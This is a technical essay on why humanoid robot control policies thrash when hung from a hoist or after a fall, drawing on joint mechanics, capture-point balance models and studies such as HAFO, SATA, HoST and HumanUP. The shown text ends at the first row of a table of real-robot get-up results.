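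Many humanoid policies, including the one that Canh and colleagues run on the G1, use a different unit, the ELU. It also passes positive inputs on unchanged, but for a negative input x it gives eˣ − 1, which levels off at −1 instead of stopping abruptly at zero. Along a straight path far from the data, each unit in the first layer either grows linearly or settles near a constant. The next layer therefore receives nearly linear inputs and responds in the same way, so an ELU network also ends up nearly linear, however many layers it has.

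Xu and colleagues' result about how quickly a network turns linear outside its training data does not carry over to these policies so easily. Their proof uses ReLU units and squared error, whereas these policies have three layers of a few hundred ELU units each and are trained on PPO's objective. Xu and colleagues also experimented with tanh, cosine and quadratic units. An ELU policy plausibly turns linear close to its training data, but they did not test this.

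A robot's body also limits how large most inputs can get. The three gravity numbers always form a vector of length 1, and mechanical stops limit the joint angles. A robot on its back gives the network a combination of inputs it has never processed, but none of them is large. Linear growth matters more for the inputs that can become large, which are joint speeds, rotation rates, commands and the policy's previous output.

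That last input closes a loop inside the controller. In a much simplified case with one joint, where the next output depends on the last one through a factor g,

next output = g × last output + c

with c standing for all the other inputs. If g is 0.8, a disturbance shrinks to about a tenth of its size in ten steps, or a fifth of a second. If g is 1.2, it grows sixfold in the same time, and if g is −1.2 it also changes sign at every step, so that the target angle swings back and forth. Training discourages such growth in the states it covers, because runaway outputs cost reward and make robots fall. It does nothing to keep g small elsewhere. The policy of Canh and colleagues takes in its six most recent outputs, which makes 174 inputs of this type. Nobody appears to have published measurements of g for a humanoid policy outside its training states, so how often it exceeds 1 there is unknown.

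Clipping can stop the growth. *SwingBot* limits the joint targets to the same range in training and on the physical robot, so the policy cannot command an angle outside that range. A clipped target may still be wrong, and if it is far enough from the joint's actual angle, it can drive the motor to its torque limit.

### How one odd action leads to an odder state

A controller's action affects the next state it has to handle, whereas a classifier's mistake on one image does not affect the next image. If an unfamiliar state leads to a poor action, the robot moves to a still less familiar state, where its next action is likely to be worse. This cycle is called compounding error, and a policy running at 50 steps a second goes through it 25 times in half a second.

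*ReactiveBFM* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in a planner for the G1 robot. The planner is a network that proposes the next stretch of movement for a separate controller to carry out. Such planners usually train on recorded movements, with a perfect history at every step. On a robot, the controller never follows the plan exactly, so the history is slightly wrong, the planner is out of its training distribution, and the errors accumulate until the robot fails. The researchers began training with perfect histories, gradually replaced them with the planner's own earlier predictions, and added random noise. In simulated tests with severe disturbances, their system completed 93.1 percent of tasks and fell in 2.0 percent. The systems they compared it with did not feed the robot's actual movements back to the planner, so we cannot tell from the comparison how much of the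 gain came from the altered training.

A policy trained by reinforcement learning handles its own small mistakes better than such a planner because it generated its own training data. It has already experienced the results of those mistakes and collected more reward when it corrected them, which is why a good walking policy recovers from a stumble. This protection covers only the states reached in training. The simulator restarted the robot when it passed a certain tilt or height, so the policy was never rewarded for actions that would bring it back from beyond that limit.

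Errors don't have to grow in states the controller wasn't trained for. Friction, damping and the floor take energy out of a moving body, and a fallen robot may reach a position in which the policy's output happens to hold it still. This would fit Landymore's remark that G1s often, but not always, thrash after a fall.

### A robot hanging still and upright

When a robot hangs motionless from a hoist by its shoulders, with its knees slightly bent and its feet just above the floor, almost all of its policy's inputs match those it would receive if the robot stood on the ground. The gravity reading is (0, 0, −1), the rotation rate and joint speeds are zero, the joint angles are close to the default pose, and the operator has commanded the robot to stand. A typical policy has no input for foot contact.

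The remaining clue is the gap between a knee's target angle and its actual angle, each of which is ordinary on its own. The gap is much smaller when the knee carries only the lower leg. Even this clue may be missing at the first step after someone switches the policy on, because the policy has no previous output yet.

When a robot hangs upright, its controller receives nearly the same inputs as when it stands, so the controller's first output should be nearly the same too. The robot then responds in an unfamiliar way, because a leg that would have pushed the trunk upward swings freely instead. Once the limbs have moved, the observations become unfamiliar as well.

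A policy with a memory has more information to act on. Han and colleagues give part of their network the last ten steps of joint and tilt readings, which is enough in principle to compare the robot's commands with its movement. The network still can't learn what a difference between the two means unless its training includes hanging.

Dong and colleagues trained simulated robots while a virtual spring pulled them upward with a force that increased as training progressed. While the spring pulled, the training program rewarded the robots for keeping their legs in the default pose instead of for following speed commands, and it added penalties for torque and fast joint motion. The policy received no measurement of the spring's force. In simulated suspension tests, its output changed by an average of 0.38 from one step to the next. The same design trained without outside forces averaged 4.52,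 about twelve times as much. Both versions had the same inputs, so the difference came from training. However, the second version also trained without forces on its hands, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the upward pull.

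## Why a hanging robot drives its limbs hard

The suspension tests by Dong and colleagues suggest that a policy has to learn not to thrash when hanging from a rope. They don't explain why a policy without that training kicks rather than holding a slightly wrong posture. The likely cause is a feedback loop in which the rope affects the tilt reading, the policy moves the legs in response, and the leg motion moves the trunk, which changes the tilt reading again.

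### How a small tilt becomes a kick

A robot hanging from a hoist swings like a pendulum. If its centre of mass is 1.5 metres below the hook and someone nudges it until the trunk leans 0.1 radian (about 6 degrees), gravity swings it back to upright in about 0.6 seconds without help from the motors. If the robot were standing, the same lean would grow about fourfold in that time unless the controller stopped it. A policy trained only on a floor was never trained on leans that correct themselves, and its reward favoured correcting leans early.

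At this point the trunk leans by 6 degrees and rotates at no more than about 0.26 radians a second, as a walking robot's trunk does all the time. The policy therefore responds much as it would on the floor, with new target angles for the hips, knees and ankles. Those targets would normally press the feet against the ground or put a foot under the falling body, but here the feet have nothing to push on. The only outside forces on the robot are gravity and the pull of the rope, so the legs move but the lean remains until the rope removes it.

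The policy updates again 20 milliseconds later. The robot's lean has hardly changed, and its legs are now in positions they would not have reached under load. A standing robot that still leans after a correction needs another correction, usually a bigger one, so training has probably taught the network to respond that way.

The moving legs also disturb the trunk. A hip motor that swings a leg forward turns the trunk backward with the same torque. If the two legs together have half the trunk's rotational inertia and swing forward at 4 radians a second, the trunk turns backward at about 2, roughly eight times as fast as the rope was turning it. The gyroscope measures this rotation, so the policy receives readings typical of a robot toppling over. The policy is then responding to a disturbance that the legs create, and the legs can keep thrashing even if the rope stops swinging.

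Even a robot that hangs perfectly still may get a first jolt from the joint targets its policy sets. In *DecAP*, Sood, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained walking policies in simulation with different PD gains. The joint angles came out much the same each time, but with low gains the policy set its targets well beyond them. If the hoist lifts the robot while the policy keeps such a target for a knee, the load disappears and the knee swings towards an angle it was never meant to reach.

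### One joint with and without the floor

A single-joint model shows how much difference the floor makes. Its numbers are illustrative and don't match any one robot exactly. The joint has a stiffness of 200 newton-metres per radian and a damping of 5. NVIDIA's *Tutorial 13*, a guide to preparing a simulated H1 for a trained walking policy, gives these values for the robot's knee and for the hip joint that swings the leg forwards.

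A leg joint moves the whole robot when the foot is planted, but only the limb beyond the joint when the foot is in the air. A mass of 47 kilograms centred 0.8 metres from the joint has a rotational inertia of 47 × 0.8², or about 30 kg·m². A shank and foot that behave like 2 kilograms at 0.4 metres from the knee have an inertia of about 0.3 kg·m².

The PD formula makes the joint act like a weight on a damped spring, so two standard formulas describe it:

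natural frequency = √(stiffness / inertia)

damping ratio = damping / (2 × √(stiffness × inertia))

The natural frequency is the rate at which the joint swings back and forth around a fixed target. The damping ratio describes how quickly the swinging dies out. At a ratio of 1 or above, the joint settles without overshooting, and near 0 it swings for a long time.

| | Foot planted | Limb free |
|---|---|---|
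| Inertia | 30 kg·m² | 0.3 kg·m² |
| Natural frequency | 2.6 rad/s (0.4 swings a second) | 26 rad/s (4.1 swings a second) |
| Damping ratio | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Acceleration from 37 N·m | 1.2 rad/s² | 123 rad/s² |

The planted column leaves out gravity, which is stronger than the spring. When the body leans by 0.1 radian, gravity exerts a torque of 47 × 9.8 × 0.8 × 0.1, or about 37 newton-metres. If the target stays where it was, the spring pushes back with only 20 newton-metres and the robot falls. To make the motor supply 37 newton-metres and stop the lean from accelerating, the policy has to set the target 0.185 radian, about 11 degrees, from the joint's actual angle.

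The same command accelerates a free limb at about 120 radians per second squared. By the policy's next update the limb is moving at 2 radians a second, and after another 30 milliseconds it reaches its top speed of about 3. At that speed, a foot 0.4 metres from the knee moves at 1.3 metres a second, which is walking pace. The limb overshoots the target by a third of the distance to it, swings back, and comes to rest within about half a second. One mistaken correction therefore produces a twitch, and the limb keeps moving only if the policy keeps changing its target.

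A limb swings hardest when its target moves back and forth at the limb's natural frequency. A policy that updates 50 times a second can produce this motion, since it gets about 12 updates in each cycle. If the target moves by half a radian each way, the limb swings by 0.77 radian each way and reaches 20 radians a second, which moves the foot at 8 metres a second. A whole leg swinging from the hip responds more slowly because it has several times the inertia. If its inertia is 1.5 kg·m², a torque of 37 newton-metres accelerates it at 25 radians per second squared.

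A policy can cause this kind of oscillation on its own, without the rope. The planted joint has almost no damping, so a good standing policy has to add some by moving the target against the joint's motion. Suppose it adds 100 newton-metres for every radian per second, which raises the planted damping ratio to about 0.7. The joint's speed then falls by about 7 percent at every update. The free limb has a hundredth of the inertia, so the same torque, held for the 20 milliseconds between updates, leaves it moving about five times as fast in the opposite direction. A drift of 0.1 radians per second grows to 12 after three updates, or 60 milliseconds, unless the torque reaches its limit first. In this model, the free limb becomes unstable once the added damping exceeds about 30 newton-metres per radian per second.

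A walking robot lifts each foot in turn without thrashing its free leg, so the policy must have learned to treat a loaded leg differently from an unloaded one. It can distinguish them using the gait clock, if it has one, or the gap between a joint's target and its actual angle. These cues help much less when the robot is commanded to stand still. In ordinary training, both legs are nearly always loaded under that command, so a policy that receives it on a hoist may well make the strong corrections that suit a planted foot. An engineer with access to the network could check this by calculating how much each joint's target changes with joint speed when the robot is standing and when it is hanging. Nobody appears to have published that calculation.

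### A virtual rope and a real one

A policy that keeps correcting should change its output a great deal from one step to the next. Dong and colleagues measured this change in their November 2025 work on HAFO, which they describe as the first walking controller that can start and operate stably while hanging from a rope.

Their simulated rope follows the equation

m × acceleration = K_p × (x_des − x) + K_d × (v_des − v) + f_ext

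where m is the mass, x and v are the position and speed of the robot's pelvis, and f_ext is any other outside force. The program chooses the position x_des to which the rope draws the pelvis, and moving it further away increases the pull. K_p is the stiffness of the virtual rope and K_d its damping. The researchers compared this with a rope that had stiffness but no damping, and the pelvis oscillated much more.

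The program strengthens the rope's pull over the course of training and varies where on the body the rope pulls, the rhythm of the pulling, and when the pull drops out. The robot therefore practises being lifted and set down as well as hanging.

The training strongly favours still legs while the rope pulls. The robot can earn up to 3 points a step for keeping its legs in the default pose, and the added torque penalty is 0.0001 times the sum of the squared joint torques. One joint at 300 newton-metres loses the robot 9 points, three times what it can earn for still legs. The robot is still penalised for tilting its trunk and pelvis, but it cannot do much about tilt on a rope, so it scores best by keeping its legs still.

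The researchers trained in one simulator and tested in another, which guards against a policy that merely exploits the quirks of its training program. They hung five controllers on the simulated rope:

| Controller | Change in output per step | Arm tracking error (radians) |
|---|---|---|
| HAFO | 0.38 ± 0.16 | 0.20 ± 0.04 |
| HAFO with a learned policy for the legs only | 1.60 ± 0.49 | 0.27 ± 0.24 |
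| HAFO trained without outside forces | 4.52 ± 1.77 | 1.16 ± 0.66 |
| Baseline: learned legs, arms replay set movements | 2.49 ± 2.38 | 0.27 ± 0.11 |
| Baseline: learned legs, arms fixed | 5.66 ± 4.50 | 0.29 ± 0.15 |

The paper's running text swaps HAFO's two figures, but the other rows of its table leave little doubt about which column each belongs to.

Both baselines changed their output several times as much as HAFO. Their spreads are almost as large as their averages, which suggests that they were fairly smooth at some times and very jerky at others. This would fit a loop that needs a disturbance to start it. The version of HAFO without force training also lost control of its arms, which were an average of 1.16 radians (66 degrees) off target. The baselines differ from HAFO in several ways besides the rope, so comparing them with HAFO gives weaker evidence about the cause than comparing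 the two versions of HAFO.

The team then ran HAFO on a physical G1. When it was started with the robot hanging from a rope, its output changed by 0.19 per step. During simulated high-altitude work, with an operator controlling the hanging robot remotely, the figure was 0.43. The robot also cleaned windows on ropes, and it resumed walking after a hoist set it on a raised platform. Dong and colleagues write that the baseline treated the rope's normal swinging as instability and responded with emergency actions that caused violent oscillations. They add that only HAFO completed the full sequence of lifting, working and landing.

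This account is the closest the literature comes to confirming the mechanism, because it comes from engineers who watched it happen on a real robot. But they didn't publish measurements of it. The paper gives hardware figures for HAFO in the suspension tests but none for the baseline, and it has no joint logs that would distinguish a response to tilt from an unstable joint. The engineers also had a reason to make the older controllers look bad. Their diagnosis fits the physics, but a log of tilt, target angles and torque from the same baseline would be much stronger evidence.

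HAFO also shows that a robot can hang quietly without sensing foot contact or the force of the rope. The paper reports stable hanging in simulation, after small adjustments to the training, for the H1-2, a Unitree humanoid 1.78 metres tall that weighs 70 kilograms. So the thrashing of a hanging H1, like the one at REK, doesn't prove that robots of that size need contact sensors.

### Does the policy command full torque?

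The clips alone are not enough to conclude that the policy drives the motors at their maximum torque. At a stiffness of 200 newton-metres per radian, a joint at rest receives the H1's reported peak of 360 newton-metres only when its target is 1.8 radians (103 degrees) from its actual position. NVIDIA limits the simulated H1's hips and knees to 300 newton-metres, and a joint at rest reaches that limit at an error of 1.5 radians.

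The network output needed for full torque depends on the action scale. With the default scale of 0.5 in LeggedGym-Ex, a joint at rest in its default pose needs an output of 3.6 to receive the full 360 newton-metres. Sood and colleagues use a scale of 0.25, which raises the required output to 7.2. Correcting a 0.1-radian lean takes an output of only 0.37 at the first scale and 0.74 at the second, so full torque needs about ten times the output of an ordinary correction. A network far outside its training data could produce an output that large, but is unlikely to do so on the first step.

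Training code often clips the outputs, but a common limit for humanoids is 100. With a scale of 0.5, that allows a target 50 radians away, or about eight full turns, so the clip has no practical effect on a robot. Only the motor's limit then restricts the torque.

Some designers set much tighter bounds. *Towards Quadrupedal Jumping and Walking for Dynamic Locomotion using Reinforcement Learning* (Olsen, Pettersen and Alexis, 2025) keeps every output of its policies between −1 and 1. An output of 1 moves a motor's target by 60 degrees for walking, and by 90 degrees for jumping in the motors that contribute most to the jump. The paper uses the wider range for jumping because a larger gap between a motor's target and its actual angle gives a higher torque. A filter then estimates from each joint's angle and speed how soon it will reach its limit, and gradually restricts the target as the joint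 gets closer to that point. This protects the joints from hitting their stops, but deliberately leaves nearly full torque available over the rest of the range.

Keeping each target inside the joint's physical range would help at some joints but not others. In NVIDIA's configuration, the H1's knee moves between −0.26 and 2.05 radians, with a default of 0.79. With its target kept in that range, a knee at rest in its default pose could receive at most 252 newton-metres. The hip's forward swing has a range of 5.7 radians, so its target could still be far enough away to produce 300. The ankle has a stiffness of only 20, so even with the joint at one end of its range and the target at the other, it would receive about 28 of its permitted 100 newton-metres. The elbow, with a stiffness of 40, could reach about 154 of its 300. These are maximums in a simulator, and the real arm motors may well saturate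 sooner.

When a limb swings away from its target at 10 radians a second, the damping term adds another 50 newton-metres of torque, so the torque reaches its limit at a smaller error if the policy reverses the target while the limb is moving fast. Even so, the limb in the one-joint model, with its foot moving at 8 metres a second, needs a peak torque of only about 155 newton-metres.

Dong and colleagues' figures cannot settle the question, because they recorded changes in output, not torque, and did not define their measure precisely. Suppose that each output is scaled by 0.25 and that the joint has a stiffness of 200. If 4.52 is the average change in each joint's output, the spring torque jumps by 226 newton-metres at every step. If it is the combined size of the change across all 29 joints, the typical jump at one joint is about 42 newton-metres. Only the larger value would soon saturate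 a motor. There appears to be no published measurement of how close a hanging humanoid's motors come to their limits.

### Robots that leave the ground on purpose

Running and jumping robots also lose contact with the floor, but they don't normally flail, so lost contact alone isn't enough to cause thrashing.

Li, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Robust and Versatile Bipedal Jumping Control through Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy for Cassie, a 31-kilogram robot made up of two legs and a pelvis. Cassie jumped 1.4 metres forwards, and its longest flight lasted 0.58 seconds. Training started from an animation of a jump on the spot, in which the feet rise half a metre. The policy earned reward for matching the animated joint angles and foot height throughout, so the reward specified what the legs should do in the air. A filter smoothed the policy's targets before they reached the PD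 controller.

The policy is also more likely than most to detect whether its feet are on the ground, because it receives the last two seconds of its own readings and outputs. Its designers chose that length to cover a whole jump, so that the network could infer contacts. In their comparison, a policy with both this long history and separate access to the last few steps learned better, as measured by reward during training, than policies with only one of the two. The comparison doesn't show how much the history helps in the air.

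Olsen, Pettersen and Alexis used a four-legged jumping robot that weighs 14.5 kilograms. Their training program tracks whether the robot is standing, flying or landing, and changes the rewards to match. In the air, it rewards a chosen set of joint angles, a level trunk and little rotation. Another term penalizes each change in the direction of a motor's torque, which discourages driving a limb back and forth. Dong and colleagues use a similar solution, a reward for the default leg pose, which also specifies what the legs should do when they have nothing to push on.

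These robots leave the ground without thrashing, so being off the ground is not enough to cause it. A jumping policy might still be unsafe on a hoist, because a jump, like a running stride, is only a brief free fall. Cassie's policy made about 19 decisions during its longest flight, at 33 a second. A standard policy on a hoist makes 3,000 decisions a minute, so even a slowly growing oscillation has time to become large.

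Every training flight also ended in a landing. After the 1.66-second animated jump, training rewarded Cassie for standing still. On a hoist, the policy would therefore go from a phase trained in the air to one trained only with the robot's feet on the ground. A jumping robot might hang quietly for a second or two and then start to kick. A laboratory could easily test this prediction with a jumping policy, a short rope and a log of the joint targets.

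### Commanding torque instead of angles

If target angles that make sense only under load are part of the problem, a policy that commands torque directly might avoid it. Sood and colleagues compared the two designs on a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, after training both policies on flat ground without pushes. On the physical robot, the angle policy failed after even small disturbances, while the torque policy withstood them and also crossed uneven ground.

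Li, Li and colleagues developed the idea further in *SATA*, their torque-based controller for the Unitree Go2. The policy makes up to 200 decisions a second, and its inputs include the joint torques, which carry fairly direct information about load. Its output passes through a model loosely based on muscle:

torque = torque limit × α × (1 − sign(α) × joint speed / maximum joint speed)

The activation α lies between −1 and 1 and changes gradually, because each value blends the new command with the previous activation. When the joint moves in the direction of the command, the available torque falls by half at half the maximum speed and to zero at maximum speed, so the motor cannot accelerate a limb past that speed. When the limb moves against the command, the motor has extra torque to stop it.

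On the physical Go2, the researchers tried four tests, with five attempts at each:

| Controller | Sideways push | Soft ground | Low tunnel | Stomp from above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SATA | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Plain angle policy | 80% | 40% | 0% | 20% |
| Unitree's built-in controller | 80% | 100% | 0% | 80% |

The researchers also lifted the standing robot's legs by hand, and the controller did not start trotting or overreact. When the robot slipped and fell on a wet surface, the controller kept running and pressed with the thigh joints without flailing. The researchers say an angle policy would typically pull in the thigh and calf abruptly in that situation.

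These tests make a reasonable case for torque policies when something blocks or presses on the robot. They are weaker evidence about hanging, since neither team hung the whole robot from a rope. Five attempts are also few, and SATA differs from the plain angle policy in more than its type of output. Its training runs began with the robot lying flat on the ground, which may partly explain why it stays calm after a fall. *SATA* and *DecAP* also share three researchers, so they aren't independent.

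The mechanics of a free limb don't clearly favour torque output either. If a torque policy responds to swinging on a rope as it would to a fall and commands 37 newton-metres, the limb accelerates just as fast as it would under an angle policy that produced the same torque. Angle control then reduces the torque as the limb nears its target and reverses it to slow the limb down, while plain torque control holds it constant until the policy changes it. SATA's policy can update the torque every 5 milliseconds, and its muscle formula weakens the push as the limb speeds up, so it would probably do better than a plain torque policy that updates 50 times a second.

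Because SATA is soft, the Go2 could not keep its body at the right height while it walked with a 5-kilogram load, and its calves often touched the ground. An angle policy carries that load easily. This weakness would affect a humanoid more than a four-legged robot, because a humanoid has to hold up its whole weight on two legs, and often on one.

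## Pushes, falls and attempts to get up

A robot on the floor can also leave its training distribution if a push tips it further than it can correct. Engineers knew fairly exactly where that limit lies long before they trained neural networks to control walking.

### Where the robot has to step

A state is recoverable if the robot's motors can still bring it to rest on its feet. *Capture Point*, a 2006 conference paper by Pratt, Carff and colleagues, looks for the limit of recoverable states by working out where the robot would have to step. A capture point is a spot on the ground where the robot can step and then come to a complete stop, and the capture region is the set of all such spots. If the region overlaps the area the feet already cover, the robot can stop without stepping. If it lies outside that area but within reach of the free leg, one step is enough. If it is out of reach, the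 robot needs at least two steps and may not be able to stop at all.

If the robot behaves like an upside-down pendulum whose weight stays at a constant height, there is only one capture point, and its position follows from a short formula:

distance to capture point = speed × √(height / g)

The distance is measured along the ground, in the direction of travel, from the point below the centre of mass. The height is that of the centre of mass.

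If the centre of mass of the 35-kilogram G1 is 0.7 metres up, the square root of that height divided by gravitational acceleration is 0.27 seconds. A push from behind of 100 newtons for 0.2 seconds sets the robot moving at 0.57 metres a second. Multiplying that speed by 0.27 seconds puts the capture point 15 centimetres ahead of the centre of mass. If the toes reach only 10 centimetres ahead, the robot has to step.

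It also has to step soon, because the capture point moves away while the leg swings. *Push Recovery of a Humanoid Robot Based on Model Predictive Control* (2016) gives the rate:

rate of change of capture point = ω × (capture point − pressure point) + push force / (mass × ω)

Here ω is √(g / height), about 3.7 per second for this robot, and the pressure point is roughly where the ground pushes on the foot. After the push ends, only the first term remains, and the gap between the two points roughly triples every 0.3 seconds. With the pressure at the toes, a gap of 5 centimetres grows to 16 in that time, so a foot that takes 0.3 seconds to land has to come down 26 centimetres ahead of where the robot stood.

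If the push is twice as hard, the capture point starts 31 centimetres ahead and is 73 centimetres ahead when the foot lands. A 73-centimetre step is more than half the G1's height of 1.32 metres, and the foot would have to average 2.4 metres a second. The robot would probably need a second step to avoid falling.

The pendulum model leaves out the limits of joints and motors. *Stability Region Based Analysis of Walking and Push Recovery Control* (2021) includes them when calculating, for forward and backward motion, which states let a biped keep its present footing and which let it complete a step. *Grounding the Three Dimensional Divergent Component of Motion* (Schuller et al., 2026) still uses a three-dimensional version of the simpler pendulum-based idea.

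### Large movements near the limit

*Capture Steps* (Missura, Bennewitz and Behnke, 2020) describes well-timed and well-placed steps as the most effective way to control balance. Swinging the arms or bending the trunk also helps, because rotating part of the body one way pushes the centre of mass the other way. This is why people windmill their arms when they lose their balance on a kerb.

Pratt and colleagues model this by adding a flywheel to the pendulum. The most effective swing applies full torque in one direction and then full torque in the other, so that the flywheel stops at the end of its range. In this model, running the motors at their torque limit is the correct response to a hard push.

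Swinging the arms helps only a little. *Learning Getting-Up Policies for Real-World Humanoid Robots* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives the limit of the G1's arm motors as 25 newton-metres, so two shoulders supply 50. If both arms together have a rotational inertia of 0.4 kg·m² and can turn through 3 radians, the swing takes about 0.3 seconds. Halfway through, a hand half a metre from the shoulder moves at nearly 10 metres a second, if the motors can turn that fast. By Pratt and colleagues' formula, the whole swing brings the capture point about 3 centimetres closer.

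Those 3 centimetres can keep a robot from falling if its foot would otherwise land just short of the capture point. They don't help when the capture point is 30 centimetres out of reach, but the robot's hand moves just as fast.

A walking policy has learned from its reward to respond to fast tilting with fast steps and, if it controls the arms, with arm movement. It does not calculate capture points, and its inputs do not mark the edge of the recoverable set. A state just outside that set produces almost the same readings as a state just inside. The policy therefore keeps commanding the same large movements even when they can no longer prevent a fall.

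Training may even favour resisting a fall that the robot cannot prevent. With Dong and colleagues' penalty of −350, and rewards and penalties that shrink by 1 percent per step of delay, postponing the fall by a fifth of a second reduces the discounted penalty by about 33 points, and the robot also collects ordinary rewards in the meantime. This estimate is calculated from a published weight, and nobody appears to have measured how much of a falling robot's movement comes from this incentive.

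The movement becomes dangerous when somebody tries to catch the robot, because that person stands where the robot is about to step and its arms are swinging at head or chest height.

### How hard a push a trained policy survives

*HWC-Loco* reports figures for pushes, all from simulation. The researchers sent robots across a mixture of flat ground, obstacles, slopes and stairs. One test abruptly changed the velocity of the robot's centre of mass, and another applied forces of up to 200 newtons and torques of up to 200 newton-metres to parts of its body for half a second. They ran each controller in 1,000 simulated environments.

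| Controller | Velocity change of 0–1 m/s | Velocity change of 1–2 m/s | Half-second force and torque |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full HWC-Loco | 95% | 81% | 76% |
| Its walking policy alone | 89% | 58% | 61% |
| AHL, an earlier method | 86% | 63% | 61% |
| DreamWaQ, adapted from a four-legged robot | 85% | 45% | 51% |

For a 47-kilogram H1, a velocity change of 1 metre a second is equivalent to a push of 235 newtons for 0.2 seconds. If the robot's centre of mass is 0.9 metres up, changes of 1 to 2 metres a second move the capture point by 30 to 60 centimetres. So an ordinary walking policy fails about four times in ten in a range where the pendulum model requires one long step or several steps to recover. These success rates are for difficult terrain, so they don't show how hard a push would topple a robot standing on a flat floor.

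The gain over the walking policy alone comes from explicit recovery training. HWC-Loco has three networks. One follows speed commands and imitates recorded human movement, another is trained only for emergencies, and the third switches between the first two.

The emergency policy starts its runs in extreme states. The simulator pushes and twists its body at many strengths, adds strong noise to its sensor readings and PD gains, and changes its speed commands as if someone were sending malicious ones. The training also restricts the robot's zero-moment point, which is where the ground's push would have to act for the robot not to start tipping:

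zero-moment point = position of centre of mass − (height / g) × acceleration of centre of mass

For a robot standing still, this point lies directly below the centre of mass. If the point moves outside the area the feet cover, the robot begins to topple. The constraint keeps the point near the middle of that area. A physical robot cannot measure the point, so another network estimates it from recent sensor readings.

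The choosing network is rewarded for following commands and penalized whenever it switches policies or the robot falls. The weight α on the fall penalty sets how cautious it is. At α values up to 50, it used the walking policy most of the time and the emergency policy only in rare dangerous states. At 200, training became unstable and the robot too cautious. At the setting the researchers preferred, the full system succeeded in 84 percent of high-speed runs on stairs, against 73 percent for the walking policy, but its caution made it follow speed commands slightly less closely.

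*HWC-Loco* describes the emergency policy as quickly lowering the body and waving the arms. The flywheel model predicts these movements, so they are probably not a defect, but they expose a person standing next to the robot to more arm movement. Both policies are meant to keep the robot from falling, and the network that chooses between them has no third option for the fifth of hard pushes that neither can handle.

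### Two causes of thrashing on the floor

A walking policy that keeps running after a fall is in a state that early termination kept out of its training. Zhuang and Zhao also point out that most simulated training for humanoids assumes that only the feet touch the ground, and ignores contacts at the knees, trunk and elbows. Such training includes no cases in which the floor stops an elbow or pushes back on the trunk.

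The robot may instead be running a get-up policy. Its designers trained it on the floor and rewarded it for raising the body, so a hard push with a leg or a sweep of an arm may be part of a motion that works. If the walking policy is the cause, the engineer should have switched it off. With a get-up policy, the robot moves this way because it switched to the intended program, so only changing that program or widening the safety distance will help.

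Video can help show whether a fallen robot is trying to get up or still running a walking policy. A robot that is getting up rolls over, gathers its legs and pushes itself up, while there is no reason to expect a walking policy to make progress when the robot is on its back. However, a get-up attempt that keeps failing can look just as disorderly, so confirming the cause would require the robot's log of which program was running.

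Eren Chen's explanation of the kick to a man's nose depends on the robot's get-up program being a trained policy, and not all of them are. He et al. describe the G1's built-in get-up controller as a hand-written sequence of joint positions, and Xu et al., in their November 2025 work on a unified fall-safety policy, also call it hard-coded. Unless Unitree had replaced it by February 2026, or the operator was using someone else's software, no training taught that robot to stand up at any cost. The built-in program could still have produced a kick, because it begins by moving the robot into a standard lying pose, and a PD controller can pull a sprawled leg into place quickly.

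### How a get-up policy learns

When a robot learns to walk, the algorithm gets feedback within a few steps, because the simulator can check whether the robot is moving at the right speed. Getting up takes seconds, and He et al. note that the trunk may have to tilt down before it can rise. The robot also pushes with its hands, elbows and back, in an order that nobody specifies. Because the rewards let the algorithm find this order itself, it can also learn violent ways of getting up.

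Huang, Ren and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem while developing HoST, the system described in *Learning Humanoid Standing-up Control across Diverse Postures*. When rewards alone shaped the motion, the simulated G1 hit the ground violently and bounced, which they attribute to its many strong motors and wide joint ranges. They trained it on flat ground, on a slope, and against platforms and walls that held up its trunk. At first, a force of 200 newtons pulled the body upward once the trunk was nearly vertical. They reduced the pull by 20 newtons whenever the robot's head reached the target height by the end of a run, until it could get up without help. When trained without this pull, the robot failed everywhere except on the platform.

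The same schedule tightened a limit on the motors. HoST's policy sets each joint's target relative to the joint's present angle:

target angle = present angle + β × output

The output stays between −1 and 1, so β is the furthest the target can be from the joint's current angle, in radians. It falls from 1 to 0.25 in steps of 0.02. With the simulated hip's stiffness of 150 newton-metres per radian, this reduces the largest spring torque from 150 newton-metres to 37.5. The limit also restricts speed, because damping cancels the spring torque once the joint moves fast enough. With a damping of 5, a free hip could reach at most 30 radians a second when β is 1 and 7.5 when β is 0.25. Huang and colleagues measured jerkiness by adding up the sudden changes in joint motion. On flat ground, the version without the limit scored 9.5 and the full system scored 2.9.

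They also penalised the network for giving different outputs in neighbouring states, which discourages oscillation. On the physical G1, the policy with this penalty stood up in all 20 attempts, five in each of four settings. Without it, the robot shook in every setting and stood up in 11 of 20 attempts.

Xialin He and colleagues split the problem of getting up into two stages in HumanUP. The first stage finds any motion that gets the robot up from one standard pose, with hardly any limits on speed or torque. The motion it found took less than a second, and they judged it unsafe for a real robot. They slowed it to eight seconds and trained a second policy to follow the slow version, with penalties for fast joints, high torque and jerky commands.

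The second stage starts from random fallen poses. To generate them, He and colleagues randomized the joint angles of a simulated lying robot, dropped it from half a metre, and ran the simulation for ten seconds to let the body settle. This produced 20,000 poses on the back and 20,000 on the front, and they trained on half of each. A policy trained only from the standard pose got up from 65 percent of the unfamiliar poses on its back, compared with 95 percent for the full version.

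HumanUP is one of the few projects with figures on how close the motors came to their torque limits. Its torque score combines two fractions, the average torque as a share of the limit and the share of readings above 80 percent of the limit. For robots starting on their backs in simulation, the two fractions add up to about 0.86 for the first-stage policy and 0.14 for the final one. A get-up motion learned without safety penalties can therefore run the motors near their limits much of the time.

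A policy can have a high success rate and still thrash. He and colleagues also trained a policy with rewards designed for animated characters, and it got up from its back in 93 percent of simulated attempts, almost as often as HumanUP. Its commands were nearly ten times as jerky as HumanUP's, and it kept jumping after it had stood up.

Xu and colleagues use one policy, called FIRM, to control the fall, soften the landing and get the robot back up. They began with five video recordings of people falling and getting up. The simulator starts the robot at a random moment in one of these movements, switches its motors off for up to a second, and lets it fall. A run ends early only when a joint or the body exceeds a speed limit. Ending runs early keeps other policies off the floor, but here it discourages fast motion. The reward also penalises high torque, hard impacts and sudden changes in momentum.

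Training on complete falls created the opposite gap. According to Xu and colleagues, a robot trained only on these would treat any small loss of balance as a full fall. They therefore joined the beginnings of falls to later stages of recovery to make examples in which the robot stays up.

### Success rates on real robots

These tests on physical G1 robots cannot be ranked against one another, because the floors, starting poses and numbers of attempts differ.

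| Controller | Who tested it | Conditions | Stood up |
|---|---|---|---|
| HoST | Huang and colleagues | ground, platform, wall, slope | 20 of 20 |
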